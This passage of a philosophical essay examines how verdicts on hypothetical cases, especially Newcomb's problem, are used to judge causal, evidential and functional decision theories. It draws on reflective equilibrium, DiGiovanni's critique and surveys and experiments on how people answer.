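Even people who accept a procedure can be unsure what it requires them to calculate. Schwarz writes in *Why would you do that?* that two-boxing is clearly right and that none of the alleged counterexamples to CDT impresses him, but that he worries about how exactly to spell the theory out. Vassend (2022) calls the debate "notoriously slippery" in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, because both theories come in several varieties and there is no agreement on what it would take for either to win.

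A defender who can always switch to another variety never has to accept a counterexample, but switching has drawbacks. Vassend points out that if evidential and causal theorists may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the difference between the theories vanishes. A defender of EDT who relies on the tickle defence may also have to accept two-boxing along with smoking.

### Disputing the verdict

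A philosopher can also accept the calculation but deny that the answer is wrong. Two-boxers do this when critics point out that CDT agents leave with $1,000. Mizrahi argues that a counterexample never refutes a philosophical theory on its own. It shows only that the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false, and one such assumption is always that intuitive judgments about hypothetical cases are a good way to find the truth.

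Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that some readers may feel tempted to pay in XOR blackmail. They hope the temptation will fade once those readers see how FDT treats the problem. If it does, the readers will have used FDT to correct their verdict. That may be reasonable, but their new verdict is not independent evidence for FDT.

### Demanding a perfect score

If a procedure is supposed to define rational choice, the demand that it never go wrong looks undeniable. In that role, EDT is a claim about every agent in every situation, so a single exception makes it false. An engineer doesn't need a procedure that never fails, so she can treat XOR blackmail as one failure and weigh it by how often it will happen and how much harm it will do.

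Even for the philosopher, the demand is risky when some verdicts may be mistaken. Suppose each verdict has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent. A perfectly correct procedure would then agree with all 20 verdicts only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so philosophers would wrongly reject it 64% of the time. Williamson (2023) calls this weakness "error-fragility" in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*. He compares philosophers who complicate a theory to fit every verdict to scientists who overfit, fitting a model so closely to their data that it also reproduces the errors.

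Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, made a related suggestion about theories of knowledge. If respecting an intuition would mean giving up a simple, systematic and largely successful theory for a complicated and idiosyncratic one, perhaps we should explain the intuition away. This advice is sensible but hard to apply here, because CDT and EDT are both simple and both succeed in nearly all everyday decisions. It therefore protects each theory equally from the cases used to support the other.

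Decision theorists have often changed the theory instead. After Andy Egan published counterexamples to CDT in 2007, Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* proposed a theory designed to accommodate those counterexamples while staying as close as possible to CDT. *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs 2010) then pointed to cases that EDT and CDT seem to get right and Wedgwood's theory seems to get wrong.

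Briggs thinks there is a systematic reason why all three theories face counterexamples. If we treat a decision rule as a voting rule whose voters are the agent's possible future selves, the troublesome cases have the structure of voting paradoxes. No voting rule can do everything we want, and by the same reasoning no decision rule can either. In most decisions the future selves would vote unanimously, so all plausible rules agree. But if Briggs is right about the decisions where they would disagree, anyone who requires a procedure to get every case right will have to reject every procedure or give up some of what they wanted from one.

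### Why philosophers look for strange cases

It would be better to test procedures on decisions that people make often and have learned to make well. But Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argued that such decisions cannot settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the two theories recommend the same acts in normal circumstances. Everyone agrees that the student should study for her exam, for example, and both theories recommend it. The verdicts that can decide between the theories therefore concern unusual situations, in which people have had no practice.

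Horwich did not conclude that the dispute was hopeless, and he gave four other reasons for rejecting CDT. First, it is more complex than EDT. Second, it implies that in some situations every possible act would be irrational. The agent in Damascus seems to be in this position, since whichever city she settles on, the other looks better. Third, it is arbitrarily biased about time, because it lets an agent act for the sake of what her act will lead to but not for earlier events that are just as closely correlated with it. Fourth, it separates what she ought to do from what she ought to hope for. A two-boxer thinks she should take both boxes but would be delighted to learn that she was going to take one.

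One can weigh these complaints about the theory without a verdict on Newcomb's problem, but they are not neutral. A causal decision theorist will say that hoping for good news and acting to get it are different things, and that EDT's mistake is to treat them as the same.

Vassend thinks that we can use ordinary decisions to distinguish the theories after all. Suppose your computer works most of the time but sometimes freezes, there is no repair shop nearby, and you know nothing about computers. You should leave it alone, because leaving it alone won't change how well it works and tinkering will probably make it worse.

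The two halves of that explanation cannot both be true under EDT. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer works when two settings match, which they do 95% of the time if nobody interferes. If you tinker by forcing one setting without knowing the other, they match half the time. If you think you are equally likely to tinker and to leave the computer alone, your overall probability that it will work is 72.5%, which rises to 95% on the supposition that you leave it alone. By EDT's measure of what an act contributes, doing nothing has therefore improved the computer's chance of working.

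But with these numbers EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone, since 95% is better than 50%, so the example doesn't refute Horwich's point about verdicts. Vassend replies that people often have no such numbers and must reason directly from the two claims about tinkering with the computer and leaving it alone. He wants a theory to reach the right verdicts "in the right way", which is stricter than requiring only the right verdicts.

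### Agreed verdicts and reflective equilibrium

Levinstein and Soares look for cases strange enough that the procedures recommend different choices, but on which people still agree. They attribute the lasting division between EDT and CDT partly to disagreement over particular problems. In Newcomb's problem, where intuitions are "notoriously divided", as Schwarz says in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a one-boxer can run the three-premise argument against CDT and a two-boxer can run it against EDT, so neither gives the other a reason to change their mind. Levinstein and Soares say that variants of Death in Damascus produce "more univocal intuitive verdicts" and so provide "probative data" for choosing between theories.

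They have a point. If a causal decision theorist herself feels that the agent should pay a dollar for an even chance of escaping Death, two of her own opinions conflict, and she can't attribute the conflict to an opponent's prejudice. However, their claim that people agree rests on judgment rather than a survey. Agreement also protects only against errors that vary from person to person. People who learned to make decisions in the same ordinary circumstances may all make the same mistake in cases involving a perfect predictor.

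Many philosophers are willing to revise even an agreed verdict. They use reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts general principles and verdicts on cases until they fit each other. Much of the history of decision theory fits this description. Dominance seems obviously sound, but in the exam case it implies that the student shouldn't study, so one restricts it to states that don't depend on the act. Nozick's story about Joe, who might avoid an academic career because of who his father may be, suggests that the dependence has to be causal. Ahmed's coin then challenges that restriction, and one must either revise it or conclude that the agent shouldn't buy the coin.

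A remark by Lewis gives the method a rationale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intuition* quotes his view that "our 'intuitions' are simply opinions" and that philosophical theories are opinions too, some particular and some general. If so, a verdict needs no special faculty behind it. It is one more belief, and it would be odd to ignore it just because it concerns a single case. A conflict with a verdict counts against a theory, but the theory may still be acceptable if it does well elsewhere. This is a more forgiving test than the three-premise argument, and probably the strongest case for using verdicts at all.

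### A procedure that matches every verdict

The satire *VDT*, posted for April Fools' Day in 2025, takes verdict matching to an extreme. It lists nine dilemmas that have troubled CDT, EDT or FDT. In one, called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who can read minds finds a traveller stranded in the desert. He will rescue her only if he foresees that she will pay him $100 once she is home. A traveller who follows CDT would see no point in paying after the rescue, so the driver leaves her there.

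The author finds that none of the three theories handles the whole list and proposes a fourth, "Vibe Decision Theory". In this theory, the agent describes the situation and the options to Claude 3.6, a language model made by Anthropic, asks which action has the best vibes, and takes that action. The author reports that Claude gave the reasonable answer in every dilemma, with a bit of prompt engineering to stop it "refusing or being silly". Its answer in one was that committing to pay the driver had "the better energy overall".

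One commenter observed that asking Claude is a well-defined decision theory, though less elegant than the others. If the aim were only to match verdicts, it would be the best theory, at least by its author's verdicts, though another commenter did not share all of them. But a language model can learn to imitate human verdicts from human writing, so its agreement with them is hardly independent support. Where people are wrong, it will probably repeat the mistake. That agreement also gives no reason to trust its answer to a dilemma unlike any that people have discussed, where we most need a theory.

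The joke doesn't challenge someone who uses reflective equilibrium, because the method requires principles that make sense of the verdicts and Vibe Decision Theory has none. It applies to anyone who would choose a procedure by its score alone. A low score could still count against a theory, since matching our verdicts could be necessary for a good theory without being enough. Another commenter on *VDT* thought it was more important to work out *why* one should do one thing rather than another across different problems.

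### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, turns that thought into an argument against the usual way of using cases. He imagines a clever friend who has spent the weekend playing a new dice game at a casino. The friend hadn't worked out the odds, but playing seemed very intuitive, so he says it makes sense to assign higher probabilities to the outcomes in which he wins. This is backwards, since he is supposed to use the probabilities to decide whether to play.

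DiGiovanni thinks that decision theorists make the same mistake, which he calls curve-fitting, when they start from a strong verdict and look for a theory that gives it. He uses "reason" to mean a consideration about the situation that makes an act worth choosing. He argues that a verdict that one should choose an act is just a claim that one has decisive reasons for choosing it. Any justification for the verdict comes from those reasons, and the verdict adds nothing to them. A reason need not rest on anything deeper. For example, "If A would certainly cause better consequences than B, prefer A" can be compelling in itself.

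He allows a reason to be vague, complicated or specific to one situation, as long as it identifies what makes the act worth choosing, so he is not saying that general principles outrank judgments about particular cases.

DiGiovanni objects to reflective equilibrium if it means that verdicts and principles justify each other directly. He thinks verdicts can't justify principles in this way, even if they are treated as fallible. He doesn't object to moving back and forth between verdicts and principles only to discover reasons, though he would prefer a different name for it.

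DiGiovanni's main example from the dispute over CDT, EDT and FDT is the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who think exactly alike each choose, without affecting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. Each most wants to defect while the other cooperates, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. CDT agents defect, while EDT and FDT agents cooperate. DiGiovanni has a strong intuition that he should cooperate, and an equally strong one that he should smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

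He looks for the reason behind each intuition. The reason for smoking seems to be that an agent shouldn't "manage the news", Lewis's phrase for choosing an act because it would be evidence of something good. The reason for cooperating seems to be that the twin is logically guaranteed to do the same. But an agent who cooperates because of that guarantee also appears to be managing the news. Unless he can explain the difference, his two verdicts rest on conflicting reasons.

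FDT's explanation is that the agent *is* her decision algorithm, so she also controls what the twin does. DiGiovanni replies that he seems to be just a human. There may be good arguments for identifying a decision-maker with an algorithm, but the fact that this would let him cooperate with his twin isn't one of them. An account of what a decision-maker is should help to settle whether to cooperate. He accuses Levinstein and Soares of reasoning in the opposite direction, because they argue for FDT mainly by showing that it gets various cases right. If the identification fails and the independent arguments for EDT are strong enough, he might accept news management after all.

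Another of his examples concerns how much outcomes are worth. A stranger who can prove that he is telling the truth asks for the $5,000 you were about to give to a malaria charity. In return he will roll a trillion-sided die and, if it lands on seven, turn the accessible universe into a utopia. If the donation would save one life, paying the stranger has the higher expected value whenever the utopia is worth more than a trillion lives. Most people feel that they shouldn't pay. One could accommodate that feeling by capping utility so that no utopia can be worth that much. DiGiovanni treats this like the casino example. A utility function is supposed to represent how much one values things, so one should consider whether a utopia really is a trillion times better than saving a life.

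He gives examples of arguments that follow his recommendation. Joe Carlsmith argues that if physics fixes both the past and the future, it is no stranger to think we make a difference to the past than to the future, which makes EDT's news management less objectionable. Wolfgang Spohn argues that an agent deliberating in front of Newcomb's boxes is discovering a commitment she had all along. On his account, that commitment influenced the predictor, so even CDT would have her take one box. Spohn's account of deliberation may be hard to believe, but his argument for it doesn't rely on one-boxing feeling right.

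Even if a verdict is not itself a reason, it could be a sign of reasons that nobody has managed to put into words. DiGiovanni accepts this possibility but doubts that the sign is strong evidence. In *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, he contrasts a chess grandmaster's hunch about a position with a beginner's. The grandmaster's is good evidence because wins and losses have corrected thousands of earlier hunches. Decision theorists do get quick feedback about reasons that are easy to state, such as the one about managing the news, because they find them soon after noticing the intuition. They have far less experience of finding reasons that take years to articulate, and any reasons still unstated after everybody has thought hard about a case would be of this kind. He would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's intuitions anticipated such reasons, but he hasn't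 seen anyone cite a track record of this.

### Do intuitions about reasons fare any better?

A verdict can be evidence even if it is not itself a reason but only a claim that there are good reasons. A doctor who says "you should take this drug" is making the same kind of claim, and her patient would be foolish to ignore her if she is usually right. Someone who uses verdicts as evidence can therefore agree with DiGiovanni about what a verdict is, and the remaining dispute is about whether verdicts are reliable.

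There the lack of feedback seems to count equally against intuitions about reasons. Nobody has found out, by winning or losing, whether it is wrong to manage the news. DiGiovanni answers that asking for feedback here would be a category mistake. When he says that it seems arbitrary to give different probabilities to the sides of a symmetrical die, he is expressing how compelling he finds a norm, not making a prediction, and such an expression can't be reliable or unreliable.

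Whether this works depends on what norms are. A normative realist thinks there are facts about what is rational that don't depend on how anyone feels about them. In a footnote to *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, DiGiovanni concedes that for a realist, expressing how compelling a norm seems is supposed to be equivalent to using the intuition as a predictor of the normative truth. A realist can then ask how reliable that predictor is, but has no more feedback about norms than about verdicts.

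An anti-realist can accept the distinction more easily, but then it is less clear why verdicts should be left out. She might say that "don't pay the blackmailer" expresses a norm she finds compelling and was never meant as a prediction either. DiGiovanni would reply that a verdict always refers to further reasons. She can deny that hers does, and he mentions that some philosophers do take certain verdicts as foundational. His only remaining reply is his own view of what a verdict is, which she rejects.

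A commenter on *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* proposed that the intuitions DiGiovanni calls normative are about the meanings of words, which speakers know firsthand. DiGiovanni replied that a person who understood the word "bad" but couldn't see why suffering was bad would be making a normative mistake, not a linguistic one. His reply is persuasive, and his argument depends on it. If the commenter were right, the judgment that it would be irrational to pay the blackmailer would show how we use the word "irrational", just as a judgment about a general principle would, and verdicts on cases would be direct evidence again.

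His method also has a practical difficulty. Causal decision theorists find it compelling that one shouldn't manage the news, and evidential decision theorists find it compelling that one should choose the act that makes a good outcome most likely. Each side has already examined its reason on its merits. Levinstein and Soares turned to Ahmed's coin hoping that an agreed verdict would break the tie. If all we can do with that verdict is return to the reasons, we have to ask whether it matters that Death will be wherever the agent goes when she can't affect where he is. Philosophers have much the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem. DiGiovanni could fairly answer that the verdict is still weak evidence, even when the reasons leave the two sides tied.

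We might be able to find out how weak the evidence is. One participant in the forum discussion *when intuitions are useful* considers the objection that nobody can calibrate intuitions, because wherever we have an independent standard to check them against, we don't need them. The participant asks why we couldn't check them there and then rely on them elsewhere. For decision theory, one could test whether people's first reactions to complicated gambles agree with the answers they reach after working out the odds. Good results would show that those people have sound instincts about gambles, but would support a verdict on Newcomb's problem only if the same instincts carry over to a world with near-perfect predictors. Horwich points out that the theories agree in familiar decisions, so no test on familiar decisions could show which theory's verdicts to trust in such a world.

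## How people answer Newcomb's problem

Nozick reported in 1969 that people divide almost evenly over Newcomb's problem, but he had asked only friends and students. Magazines, psychologists and philosophers have since collected several thousand more answers. In some groups about nine people in ten take one box, and in others nearly three in four take both. Anyone who uses verdicts on this case to judge decision procedures has to decide whose verdicts to use and find out whether those people would answer the same way if the question changed slightly.

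### The early counts

In 1974, after Martin Gardner had discussed the problem in *Scientific American*, 652 readers sent in their choices, and 483 of them (74%) would take one box, according to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. These readers were not a random sample, and they had just read an argument for each side, so they were partly judging the arguments. Wolpert and Benford (2010) recount that Gardner said his second column on the problem brought in more mail than any other. They also report that Newcomb, with whom Benford had written several papers, would take one box himself because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".

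Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979, and 17 of their 19 participants took one box. They may not have understood, however, that their choice could not affect the prediction. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to remove this doubt by making the predictor a fictitious computer program that worked from a database. Of their 40 participants, 26 (65%) still took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence what is in the box, although they wouldn't say they believe it.

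These samples are too small to show that the computer program made a difference. A result of 17 out of 19 is compatible with a rate of about 69% to 97% in the wider population, and 26 out of 40 with a rate of about 50% to 78%.

### What philosophers answer

David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in 2009, in the first PhilPapers Survey, and published the results in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014). Of 931 respondents, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 21.3% towards one. The rest were undecided, were unfamiliar with the problem or held some other view. Of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question in the second survey, in 2020, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Another 714 skipped it or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Among the 48 respondents who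 specialise in decision theory, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, warn against comparing the two surveys' main figures, so those figures do not show that both answers gained support. The second survey covered many more departments, made it easier to endorse several answers at once, and left people who skipped a question out of its percentages. Counting only the people who picked a side removes the last difference.

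| Group | People who picked a side | Share of them who two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 75 of 217 | 47% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 490 of 931 | 60% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 27 of 31 | 70% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | about 750 of 1,071 | 56% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | about 45 of 48 | 78% |
| Users of LessWrong, 2012 | 804 of 1,183 | 10% |

The figures for 2009 and for LessWrong come from *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on LessWrong, which is a discussion forum where Yudkowsky has published many of his arguments. More than half of the undergraduates surveyed did not know the problem well enough to answer, so the 47% describes an unusually well-informed minority.

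Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein reviewed all the polls they could find. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarises their review and reports that philosophers tend to favour two boxes, other groups tend to favour one, and the largest samples come closest to an even split.

### Two nearly identical studies

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* was designed to have larger samples than the early experiments and to give some assurance that participants understood the question. Its version replaces the boxes with a game show, where the host offers you $1,000 that you may take or refuse. A machine has already predicted what you will do. If it predicted that you would refuse, $1 million went into your bank account before the show; otherwise, nothing did. You can't check your account. The machine has made 2 million predictions so far, all of them correct. Refusing the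 $1,000 is equivalent to one-boxing, and taking it is equivalent to two-boxing.

In the first study, 84 of 99 participants (84.8%) one-boxed. In the second, only 31 of 92 (33.7%) did. The researchers had expected a one-boxing majority both times. They had made three changes between the studies:

- They added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about you before you arrive and uses it to make the prediction. The first description left open how the machine worked, so a participant could have imagined that it somehow received information from the future.
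- They asked four comprehension questions instead of two. The first pair covered only the outcomes in which the machine is right. The new questions asked what happens when it is wrong. (Two of the four are identical as printed, presumably by mistake.)
- They recruited through the website Prolific instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Since the researchers made all three changes at once, nobody can tell from these results which one mattered. Finding out would require randomly assigning people to versions that differ in only one respect, and preferably to all eight combinations. The researchers suspect the comprehension questions, because most of Shafir and Tversky's participants one-boxed even though their description already included something close to the added sentence. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on 40 people who answered a different version some thirty years earlier.

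Their explanation is that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, even if they would not say there is one. Asking about the machine's possible errors interrupts this habit by drawing attention to the fact that the money is either in the account or not. A one-boxer could object that these questions lead the participant through every cell of the payoff table, which is how two-boxers argue for their answer. The researchers think the original two questions may have nudged people towards one-boxing, so it is not obvious what a neutral set of questions would be.

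The number of people they excluded is another reason for caution. They dropped 244 of the 343 people recruited for the first study and 228 of the 320 recruited for the second, or 71% each time, for failing attention checks, ignoring instructions or getting any comprehension question wrong, including questions about a second, unrelated story. To stay in the second study, participants had to work out what would happen if a machine with a perfect record made a mistake. People who find such a mistake hard to take seriously may be more likely both to fail that question and to one-box. If so, the extra questions changed who was counted, and may or may not have changed how anyone reasoned. If the 228 people dropped from the second study had one-boxed at the rate found in the first, 70% of all 320 recruits would have one-boxed.

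### Do people choose for the theories' reasons?

Participants in both studies also imagined waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. The researchers predicted that two-boxers would prefer to learn that they had one-boxed. Horwich counted this split between what people choose and what they hope they chose against CDT, but defenders of CDT accept the split. James Joyce, for example, distinguishes an act's "auspiciousness", its value as news, from its "efficacy", its value as something to do. He holds that only efficacy should determine the choice.

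The prediction failed. 9 of the 15 two-boxers in the first study, and 56 of the 61 in the second, preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. One-boxers overwhelmingly preferred to learn that they had one-boxed.

CDT and EDT agree that having one-boxed is the better news, so a participant who believed the description and cared only about money should have hoped to learn that she had one-boxed. Over 90% of the two-boxers in the second study said they hoped to learn that they had two-boxed. They may have doubted that the machine would be right about them, or they may have taken the question to ask whether they stood by their choice. Whatever the reason, they chose as CDT recommends, but their answers showed no sign of the distinction that causal decision theorists use to defend that choice.

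A third prediction also failed. Many people are "future-biased", meaning that they would, for instance, rather have a pain behind them than ahead of them. Two-boxers argue that the contents of the box are already settled, so the researchers thought two-boxers might be more future-biased than one-boxers. They found no association between future bias and two-boxing in either study.

One-boxers often don't reason the way evidential decision theory (EDT) does, even though it recommends one-boxing. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers were following EDT. Their reasoning was about committing oneself to one-boxing, and after some discussion, many of them agreed that it also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, a case where EDT recommends two-boxing. These students were closer to updateless choice, though presumably few of them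 had heard of it.

This weakens the argument that most people one-box and so share the intuition behind EDT, which a good theory should respect. The researchers reject that argument because a majority of their second sample two-boxed. They also suggest that ordinary judgments fit CDT, since people seem to one-box when they tacitly assume that their choice affects the money and to two-box when they don't. But this suggestion depends on their explanation of why the two studies' results differed, which is untested because three things changed between the studies at once.

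In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) also expects one-boxing to lose its appeal once people understand how the prediction works. He describes predictors that could exist today, which sort people into categories and predict each person's choice from what others in the same category have chosen. He hopes everyone will see that two-boxing is correct against such a predictor. Shafir and Tversky's program worked in roughly this way, and most of their participants one-boxed, though the participants read a much shorter description than Neal's.

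### Playing against an AI for three dollars

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people. In two of them, participants chose between the boxes' contents once, for real money. One box held $1 and the other held either $3 or nothing. Some participants heard that an AI system had predicted their choice and that the $3 was there only if it had predicted one-boxing. Others heard that a random device had determined the contents. Participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, and it made no real predictions.

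In the first experiment, 41% one-boxed with the AI and 26% with the random device. In the second, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with the random device. The random-device group is a useful control because none of the theories recommends leaving a dollar behind when the other box was filled at random. The participants who did so had passed a comprehension check. Some of the one-boxing in the other studies probably also came from people who would have one-boxed with a random device, but those studies had no control group to measure how much.

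Naito and Shirado interpret the additional one-boxing as a shift towards evidential reasoning, in which people treat their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. But the participants' beliefs don't fit EDT very well. In the second experiment, they thought on average that the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, EDT values one-boxing at 0.62 × 3 = $1.86 and two-boxing at 1 + 0.38 × 3 = $2.14, so it recommends two-boxing. With these prizes, it recommends one-boxing only if the accuracy is above 66.7%. Some participants must have estimated a higher accuracy than that. If they were applying EDT, one would expect one-boxers to give higher estimates than two-boxers, but the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly.

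In a third experiment, participants read stories with a similar structure, such as one about a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. Participants chose the equivalent of one-boxing 11% of the time when the story had no predictor, 27% when the predictor was an AI and 37% when it was a human expert. So the effect also occurs with human predictors, and people respond to who makes the prediction as well as to the payoffs.

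In the fourth experiment, people played the box game for five rounds and saw the results. For half of them, the AI predicted two-boxing every time, so anyone who one-boxed got nothing that round. One-boxing declined, but 31% still one-boxed in the last round.

### Changing the prize

In his 1969 article, Nozick presumed that everyone would two-box if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken and many people would take one box. Naito and Shirado's results support Neal. Their participants estimated the predictor's accuracy at about 62%, and more than 40% of them one-boxed even though the prize was only three times the sure amount. That share is well above zero even after allowing for the 15% who one-boxed with the random device.

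Nozick returned to the problem in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) and varied the amount in the transparent box. Many two-boxers feel inclined to leave that box behind if it holds only $1, and many one-boxers feel inclined to take it as well if it holds $900,000. He concluded that people are not completely confident in either line of reasoning, and proposed a theory that gives some weight to both. If the $1 million prize is instead cut to $1,001, taking only the opaque box looks foolish to many people who would have taken it alone for $1 million.

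Such a change of mind may be consistent for a one-boxer. A follower of EDT one-boxes only when the predictor's accuracy exceeds a threshold that rises with the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,001, the threshold is 99.95%. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected value under EDT is $990.99 for one-boxing and $1,010.01 for two-boxing, so a consistent follower of EDT switches to two-boxing. They also switch when the prizes are $900,000 and $1,000,000, unless the predictor is more than 95% accurate.

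CDT does not justify a two-boxer's switch to one-boxing when the $1,000 becomes $1, because it recommends taking the extra money however little there is. If she doesn't care about a dollar when she may be about to win a million, CDT permits either choice. But her indifference wouldn't explain why she would prefer to leave the dollar.

MacAskill's explanation is that people hedge. Someone who is unsure whether CDT or EDT is right can ask how much is at stake according to each theory, and weight the answers by how likely she thinks each theory is to be correct. In the standard problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT puts one-boxing ahead by $979,000, while CDT puts two-boxing ahead by only $1,000. She should therefore one-box even if she is nearly certain that CDT is true. In general, if *p* is the predictor's accuracy and *r* is the small prize divided by the large one, she one-boxes when

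her credence in EDT > r / (2p − 1)

| Transparent box | Prize in the opaque box | EDT one-boxes if accuracy exceeds | A hedger one-boxes if her credence in EDT exceeds (99% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 50.00005% | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | $1,500 | 83.3% | 68% |
| $900,000 | $1,000,000 | 95% | 92% |
| $1,000 | $1,001 | 99.95% | never |

A hedger changes her answer in both directions, as Nozick described. Hedging assumes that we can compare a dollar of advantage according to CDT with a dollar of advantage according to EDT. This seems natural when both theories measure the same winnings, but a convinced causal decision theorist may reply that EDT's $979,000 is not an advantage at all.

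Hedging also makes poll answers harder to interpret. The LessWrong post *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* distinguishes whether you would one-box, given your uncertainty, from whether the best theory recommends it. Someone who gives one-boxing theories a one in ten chance of being right might one-box when the larger prize is 1000 times the smaller, but not when it is only twice as large. The PhilPapers question was "one box or two boxes?", so a philosopher who accepts CDT but would one-box to be on the safe side could have answered "one box" for what she would do or "two boxes" for what CDT recommends.

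There is little evidence that people actually hedge. In a poll reported in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, most of the LessWrong users who answered were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, so they were not hedging much. One commenter there may have been hedging when he said he wouldn't risk a million dollars for an extra thousand on the strength of arguments about a problem that bored him. Another user asked him what he would do if the prize were $1,500 and the predictor had been right 999 times out of 1,000. He said that he would two-box, and then changed his mind again. EDT favours one-boxing in that case, with an expected $1,498.50 against $1,001.50, but his first reply is what a hedger would say if he gave EDT less than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

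Doubt about whether the choice affects the box could also lead people to one-box. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argues that anyone who faces Newcomb's problem ought to have at least a small suspicion that it does. Suppose she has this suspicion but is certain that CDT is correct. If her choice does affect the box, one-boxing raises her chance of finding the million from 1 − *p* to *p*. Under CDT, she should then one-box when her credence that it does exceeds r / (2p − 1), which is the same formula as the hedger's. With the usual prizes and a 99% accurate predictor, a credence of about one in a thousand is enough.

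To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary both the prizes and how obvious it is that the choice comes too late to affect what is in the box. For example, the experimenter could hand the sealed box to the participant's friend before the explanation begins. This should reduce one-boxing if people suspect a hidden influence, but make little difference if they accept that there is none and are unsure which theory to follow.

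### Why do specialists two-box?

The more decision theory people have studied, the more likely they are to two-box, at least among philosophers. Of those who picked a side in 2009, 47% of undergraduates, 60% of faculty and 70% of specialists chose two-boxing. Specialists may understand the problem better and so be right more often. Teachers and textbooks may also have persuaded them, whether or not two-boxing is right. Or people who already find two-boxing compelling may be more likely to take up decision theory and stay in it.

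LessWrong poses a difficulty for anyone who defers to the specialists on this problem. Many of its users have also thought about the problem at length, and 90% of those who picked a side one-boxed. According to the post that reports the figures, these users are on average less philosophically sophisticated than professional philosophers, and nearly everything published on the forum about decision theory either argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Commenters added that the forum may attract people who already lean that way. Training and selection could therefore explain this majority too, so a one-boxer who attributes the specialists' answer to their education should consider whether the same explanation applies to the forum's answer.

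Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* satirizes the appeal to expertise. A visitor learns about electrical outlets that never hurt children, animals or freshmen. Only the "shock-avoidance experts" put their fingers in, and they get shocked. The dialogue is unlikely to convert two-boxers, who will answer that leaving with less money doesn't show that one chose badly. But it shows why a one-boxer would not defer to specialists as she might defer to doctors, because the specialists' record of success is itself in dispute.

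Differences in general outlook explain little of the pattern. Two-boxers in the 2009 survey were more likely to be atheists, and specialists are more likely to be atheists than other philosophers are. But the correlation between two-boxing and atheism was only 0.125, so atheism accounts for less than 2% of the variation in answers.

Surveys that question each group only once can't separate the effects of training from those of selection. Researchers would have to ask students before their first course in decision theory and then follow them for years. If the students who went on to specialise were already two-boxers at the start, selection would be the better explanation. Something about the course would be the better explanation if they started out evenly divided and changed their minds while taking it.

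That would still leave open whether the course had taught students something or only persuaded them. Suppose a university randomly assigned students to teachers who covered the same arguments but disagreed about the answer. If students ended up agreeing with whichever teacher they had, we would have little reason to think their answers showed understanding. If both groups moved towards two-boxing, the arguments would be the more likely cause, though persuasive arguments can be wrong.

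Giving the two game show descriptions to specialists would also be worthwhile. Among ordinary participants, one-boxing fell by 51 percentage points from one study to the other. Specialists who answered both the same way would at least have a verdict that doesn't depend on the wording. Researchers should also ask specialists the question about waking up with no memory of the choice, and ask separately what they would do and what it is rational to do. A specialist who two-boxes because of CDT should hope to learn that she one-boxed. If most of those who two-box don't hope for this, their answers agree with CDT for some other reason.

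## The method of cases in philosophy

Philosophers use invented cases in nearly every part of their subject, and researchers have tested some of those cases much more thoroughly than Newcomb's problem. Cohnitz (2020), in *Thought Experiments and the (Ir-)relevance of Intuitions in Philosophy*, quotes Joel Pust's examples of this "method of cases", which come from theories of knowledge, causation, free will and personal identity and include Newcomb's problem. ("Intuition" is the usual word in this literature for a verdict.)

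### Gettier's counterexamples

Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, you know something if you believe it, it is true, and you have good enough reason to believe it. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963), a three-page paper, persuaded most of them that the definition was wrong.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. So his belief is true and he has good reason for it, but Gettier thought it clear that the belief isn't knowledge.

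In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

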